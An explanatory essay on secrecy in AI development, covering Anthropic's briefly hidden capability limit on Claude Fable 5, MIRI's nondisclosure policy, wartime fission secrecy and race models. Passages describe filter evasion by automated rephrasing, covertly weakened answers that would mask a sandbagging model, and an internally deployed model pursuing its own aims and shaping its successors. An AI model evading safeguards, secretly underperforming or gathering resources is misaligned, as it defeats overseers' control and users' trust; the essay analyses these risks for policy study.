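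Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June, removing the estimate from this passage but keeping its reason for limiting such requests. In its *System Card* (2026), the company says it worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop the developers most willing to break it. According to Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic later said its main targets were foreign adversaries.

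### Why Anthropic hid it

If Fable could speed up AI research, selling it to everyone would speed up the least careful developers too. Five days before the release, Anthropic had called for an option to slow down. A company that fears recursive self-improvement has good reason not to sell its competitors a tool for it. Mowshowitz thought keeping such a tool from competitors was a legitimate aim, even if Anthropic also wanted to protect its business. But he saw some tension with the rest of the system card, where Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not doubled the pace of the company's progress.

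The argument for secrecy is that a visible limit is easier to get around. An attacker can automatically make slight changes to a request until the filter stops catching it. The UK AI Security Institute had recently used a method like this to defeat some of Anthropic's filters. A hidden limit gives the attacker no clear signal, because a slightly worse answer might be an ordinary mistake. The company can therefore make a hidden filter narrower, so it affects fewer innocent users.

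*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why Anthropic did not also use hidden limits against cyberattacks, which seem more urgent, if those limits work so well. One commenter thought China would need only a few hours to learn the pattern and treat a weakened answer as a refusal. Another doubted this because a developer that had never seen the model at full strength would have nothing to compare the weakened answers with.

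### The objections

The limit could also have hampered AI safety research, much of which uses the same methods as frontier development. The essay reports that many safety researchers could not tell whether their work would trigger the limit and were reluctant to use Fable at all. A hidden limit is harder to correct than a visible filter, because users can't report mistakes they don't know about. Lambert wrote that he could not trust the world's best model in his own field, and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned".

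Ready, who trains small models for a travel website, pointed out that after a bad answer he would not know whether Claude was confused, his problem was impossible or a hidden rule had taken effect. Suppose Fable gives poor answers to 5% of ordinary requests and to every request that the limit catches. The limit would then cause about 0.6% of a developer's poor answers if it caught 0.03% of their requests, but about 90% if it caught 30%. A developer who doesn't know how often the limit catches their requests has reason to distrust every poor answer. The limit would also have made it harder to recognise a misaligned model that was deliberately underperforming, since both would look much the same to the user.

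Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while weakening the model for others who tried, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's power would grow. According to Fortune (2026), he proposed instead that the company with the top model should not use it for frontier research, but everyone else should be able to. Howard thought this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, but a close competitor could still use the top model to build a better one. The competitor would then have to stop using its new model for frontier research, which might slow it down. But a company that had to give its rivals this advantage might prefer not to release its best model.

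Howard's criticism was still a good test of Anthropic's reasoning. If using Fable to build frontier models is dangerous, it is dangerous at Anthropic too, unless Anthropic's safeguards are much better than everyone else's. In November, Anthropic accepted a small restriction on itself, the 14-day wait.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was more worried about the political damage. He wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had secretly imposed limits on its competitors and described them as a safety measure. The suspicion this creates makes lawful cooperation harder, because companies that want an antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown have to persuade officials that they will not use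 it against competitors.

### Apology and reversal

Anthropic gave way late on 10 June, the day after the release. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see which safeguards were in place and why. Anthropic's apps now send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen another model to answer instead.

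Anthropic warned that the visible filter would flag more harmless requests, because it had to be broader to be equally hard to evade. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was soon moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The reader said the answers were still good enough that they would not have noticed the change without the notice. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Anthropic's visible biology filter had already been so cautious that it flagged the question "What is protein?"

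Mowshowitz argued that a visible limit would do less harm than a hidden one even if it caught ten times as many requests, because a hidden limit worries far more people than it affects. Users who know a filter caught their request can appeal, rephrase it or use another model. The people the filter is meant to stop can rephrase too, and one researcher joked that Fable would help with his work as long as he wrote "for safety reasons" every six words.

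In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) still wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development entirely. Lambert praised the quick reversal but said it did not fully restore trust.

Two days later the US government imposed a much broader limit. Anthropic announced on 12 June that the government had ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using Fable, reportedly because Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity filters. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic had to suspend the model for all customers to comply. Anthropic disagreed with the order but at least knew about it and could object publicly.

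### A mild form of covert intervention

Anthropic's hidden limit was far milder than sabotage. The company weakened only its own product, and only for work that its terms already prohibited. It also published the policy, although it planned to hide each use. The policy still angered many people within hours, including safety researchers who usually sympathise with Anthropic. A company that secretly damaged a competitor's models could expect a much worse reaction if people found out.

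The limit was in place too briefly to show whether it would have slowed any rival, and a developer could have switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or another model. Anthropic disclosed the limit itself, so its quick discovery is not evidence that covert measures usually come to light. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that outsiders would find it very hard to detect an undisclosed limit, especially one that affected only a few people. A company could also use the same methods to make a model less honest on certain subjects, perhaps under pressure from a government.

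The case is better evidence about Anthropic's judgment. The company apparently kept the limit narrow to protect ordinary users, and did not foresee how much distrust the secrecy would cause. Forethought argues that the policy also plausibly conflicted with Anthropic's own constitution for Claude, which says that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear that it is not doing so. Critics pointed out the problems within a day, and Anthropic changed course. If Anthropic had also kept the policy itself secret, nobody outside the company could have corrected the mistake.

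Forethought wants AI companies to promise not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind, and to announce any others prominently, not in an obscure part of a long document. An employee who discovered a hidden limit could then report it as a broken promise.

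## What secrecy does to a race

Anthropic's hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 lasted about a day, but AI companies keep many other secrets for much longer. A safety-minded company can slow a rival down by hiding its own research findings. Hiding how capable its models are affects how hard the rival thinks it has to race, and hiding its plans for dealing with rivals affects what they fear.

### Withholding research findings

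In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. Under a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", it kept results inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected this to improve safety.

MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) explains that a theory of how to build safe AI might also help people build more capable AI. Probability theory, for example, cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation, could be published without making anybody's computer faster. MIRI could not tell in advance which of these its own insights would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

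The policy was also meant to help MIRI's researchers think. Some had been avoiding ideas because they had not had time to work out whether the ideas were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. MIRI acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main secret project had "largely failed". Its executive director, Nate Soares, did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Outsiders could not help him find out, because they had not seen the work. Plenty of research done openly also fails, so the failure is weak evidence against secrecy. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018)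 had reported Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as saying that the policy would at least generate data about its consequences, but the secrecy made that data hard to interpret.

A frontier AI company has a more immediate reason to withhold findings, because its competitors could use a better training method straight away. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some strategically important papers for six months.

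Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that publishing methods brings competitors closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, companies differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the front. Suppose a developer needs six months to make a nearly finished AI safe. A developer eight months ahead of its rivals can do this work and keep its lead, but one only two months ahead cannot. A large lead would also let a developer use a safe design that runs more slowly than an unsafe one.

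On the other hand, Bostrom thinks outside criticism may improve safety more than it improves capability. A developer soon notices if its model cannot do a task, but can keep believing that the model is safe until something goes wrong. He therefore wants companies to share safety methods and information about risks, provided they do not reveal too much else. He is more cautious about publishing methods that make AI more capable, though this does less harm if the critical stage of development is many years away, because the methods would have spread by then anyway. But if a company plans to stop publishing when that stage arrives, its openness now does not commit it to sharing the benefits later.

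A leader can also offer its findings in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A leader that had already published everything would have no findings left to offer.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

In 1939 a group of physicists tried to keep Germany from learning how to build an atomic bomb. Scientists had just discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps an explosion.

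On 2 February Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a research group in Paris. Szilard suggested that physicists might need to stop publishing on fission, and said he would cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened next from letters and interviews. Two days after Szilard's letter, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

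Szilard tried again that month, after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Under his new plan, researchers would still send papers to journals to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority. Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. Two prominent British physicists offered their support, and a rival American group in Washington promised to cooperate.

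Joliot refused in early April. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes this to a letter that one group sent to a journal before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart gives a fuller explanation. The French had learned of an American news report that wrongly credited the Washington group with their discovery, so the secret seemed to be out already. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose credit for their work and the funding to continue it.

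On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments, which began to support research. One group's refusal had defeated a plan that most of the others had accepted, much as one company could defeat a coordinated pause.

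The physicists had more success in 1940. Szilard held back a paper showing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one that suggested a route to plutonium. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not noticed its connection with fission. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee to screen papers before journals printed them. Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission. Breit expected the papers to be published eventually with their original dates, so authors would still get credit. The war had also changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier.

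The idea of a reactor could not have stayed secret for long. Between June 1939 and February 1940, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that one was possible with a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. Secrecy could also alert competitors. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

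### What the graphite secret achieved

The most promising example of useful secrecy is a measurement of graphite, a form of carbon. A moderator has to slow neutrons without absorbing many of them, and in the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few. Szilard wanted to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but he withheld the result when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to.

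German scientists later concluded that graphite would not work and relied on heavy water instead, which made their program vulnerable to the attacks on the heavy water plant at Vemork. Weart suggested that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) casts doubt on the view, often held by historians, that Germany rejected graphite for its reactors because of mistakes the physicist Walther Bothe made in January 1941. Park and colleagues recalculated his results with modern data and concluded that the graphite he tested was unsuitable. It absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the best American graphite, mainly because it contained about seven parts per million of boron. The Americans made theirs from unusually pure Pennsylvania petroleum coke. Germany had also imported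 American coke, but the shipments stopped in January 1940.

The Americans nearly gave up on graphite themselves. Bothe and Fermi both got similarly discouraging results from tests in January 1941, according to EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program*, and the Americans found the purer coke only later that year.

Publication could still have helped the Germans by convincing them that impurities were the problem. But Werner Heisenberg had already predicted roughly the right value for pure carbon, and another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months of Bothe's test. Bothe apparently never heard about Hanle's finding directly, so poor communication within the German project may have mattered as much as American secrecy. Even with the right measurement, Germany would have needed tons of purer graphite during the war. Similarly, withholding a training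 method will barely slow an AI company that lacks the chips to use it.

### How knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

A company that hides how capable its models are may hope to keep rivals from racing harder. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how this could work.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Whatever precautions the losers took, the winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

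Each team values building a safe AI itself at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams and ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who builds the safe AI, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, *e* at 1 and *µ* at 2, the results are as follows:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Average chance of disaster |
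|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% |
| Only their own capability | Half the winner's capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capability | The winner's lead, up to 1 | 42% |

If neither team knows even its own capability, each has a 50% chance of winning. Cutting its safety level by 0.01 would raise a team's chance by half a percentage point, but it would also add one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects cancel out, so neither team has a reason to reduce its safety level.

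A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions if it is weak, because it will probably lose otherwise. A strong team can still win while being careful.

When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.2 and its rival has 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.7, and the rival could beat it by choosing 0.29. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2, where the rival can match its score only by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If the leader had known only its own capability, it would have chosen 0.6, and the chance would have been 40%.

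Information has the opposite effect when the gap is large. If the rival's capability were only 0.1, a leader who knew this could take every precaution and still win, so the chance of disaster would fall from 40% to zero. With these figures, the harm information does in close races outweighs its benefit in uneven ones.

### What the result depends on

The ranking changes if the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows the other's.

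The safest case is also hard to achieve, because an AI company can test its own models even if it doesn't know how close it is to superintelligence. Its choice is usually whether to tell others what it has found.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, so a higher score only improves a team's chances. It finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. In the paper's main example, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once a lead of 0.1 gives more than about a 65% chance of winning. If AI research soon speeds itself up, small leads may become decisive, which would strengthen the case for hiding capability. Disclosure may be safer if luck and later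 discoveries matter more.

A close race can be less dangerous than one in which a competitor lags behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a capable and very hostile laggard may gamble on a risky technology while it is still behind, whereas a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable waits until it has caught up.

Both race models also assume that each side makes sensible guesses about what it cannot see, but people often assume the worst. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States rushed to build its own, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Albert Einstein, who had helped start the American atomic bomb project, later said he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would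 fail to build a bomb.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give examples where secrecy seems to have kept a race from starting or speeding up. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without prompting its rivals to do the same. The United States, by contrast, gave its satellite programme a higher priority after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957. Secrecy worked for South Africa partly because few people suspected how far it had got. The frontier AI companies are widely known to be racing, so their secrecy is less likely to reassure rivals.

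### Models that outsiders never see

Hiding a model's capability from rivals usually means hiding it from the public as well. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that a company might use a model to automate its research without realising that the model was pursuing its own aims. The model could gain access to more of the company's resources and influence the design of its successors before outsiders knew it existed. A company that kept control of its model could still gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone responded.

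The race model leaves out these dangers because nothing happens in it until somebody wins. It also leaves out the help outsiders could give. An independent researcher cannot find a flaw in an AI system the company has not disclosed, and a government cannot prepare for abilities it does not know about.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their company could safely release its strongest models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

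A partial leak like this may be worse for a race than either silence or full disclosure. A rival learns that a stronger model exists, but not whether it is two months ahead or ten. If the rival believes the gap is small, it may cut corners to catch up, whereas it might give up on winning if it knew the gap was large.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that before a company deploys a highly capable model internally, it share its test results and a description of its safeguards with cleared employees and government agencies instead of with everyone. The agencies could then prepare for the model without the company having to show competitors in detail how far ahead it is. Bostrom notes that telling agencies would also make it easier for a government to take over the project, which companies may fear and some citizens may welcome.

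### Plans towards rivals

A company planning to disable a competitor's computers might want to hide the plan so that the competitor could not prepare. But it would need engineers to develop the attack, managers to fund it, and probably lawyers and security staff to conceal it. If each person who knew had an independent 1% chance per year of revealing the plan, 30 people would have a 26% chance of exposing it within a year and 60% within three years. With 300 people, the chance would be 95% within a year.

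A company could reduce the risk by telling each person only part of the plan. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, did this with a workforce of more than 100,000. But despite wartime security and censored mail, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. An AI company has less control over its staff, who can resign, join a competitor or talk to a journalist. The Axios report shows that staff already discuss sensitive internal disagreements with outsiders.

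Rivals may react to a plan they only suspect. Critch expected a known plan of this kind to make them hurry. A team that expects the winner to attack it has more reason to dread a rival's success, which could make disaster more likely. In the race model with two teams, *µ* at 2 and both capabilities public, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 23% to 42%.

Suspicious rivals might also refuse to admit outside evaluators, because a report on where a company keeps its models and how it protects them would be very useful to a saboteur. Their refusal could undermine an agreement to slow down even if the suspected company had no plan to attack anyone.

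Secrecy also removes a check on the plan, because most of the people who know about it will have agreed to help, and each has a reason not to reconsider the decision.

Bostrom thinks developers should generally be open about their goals and how they govern themselves. Competitors who expect to benefit from a company's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. He suggests developers could own shares in one another, work on joint projects or promise to collaborate.

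### What to hide, and from whom

A company cannot hide everything about its progress and also prove that it is keeping an agreement to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust such an agreement needs. Embedded evaluators who report only whether the company has complied would reduce this conflict. But if companies agreed to pause at a certain level of capability, the first to pause would reveal that it had reached that level. Its rivals would then know the level was within reach, and any that ignored the agreement might try harder to get there.

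Hiding a method that makes AI more capable mainly helps the company that found it, probably for months rather than years, because the leading companies are close in capability and their employees change jobs. The public benefits only if the company uses its lead to make its models safer. Hiding a safety method gives the public no such benefit, unless the method would also make dangerous models more capable. It also keeps competitors from using the method, though careless ones might have ignored it anyway.

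The case for hiding an unreleased model's exact capability from rivals is stronger when the race is close and a small lead could decide it. That case weakens as soon as rivals start to guess the capability, and it does not justify hiding the model from evaluators or the government. Secrecy helps a plan to attack a competitor only until somebody reveals it. A company with no such plan would do better to say so publicly and give its employees a safe way to tell an evaluator if that changes.
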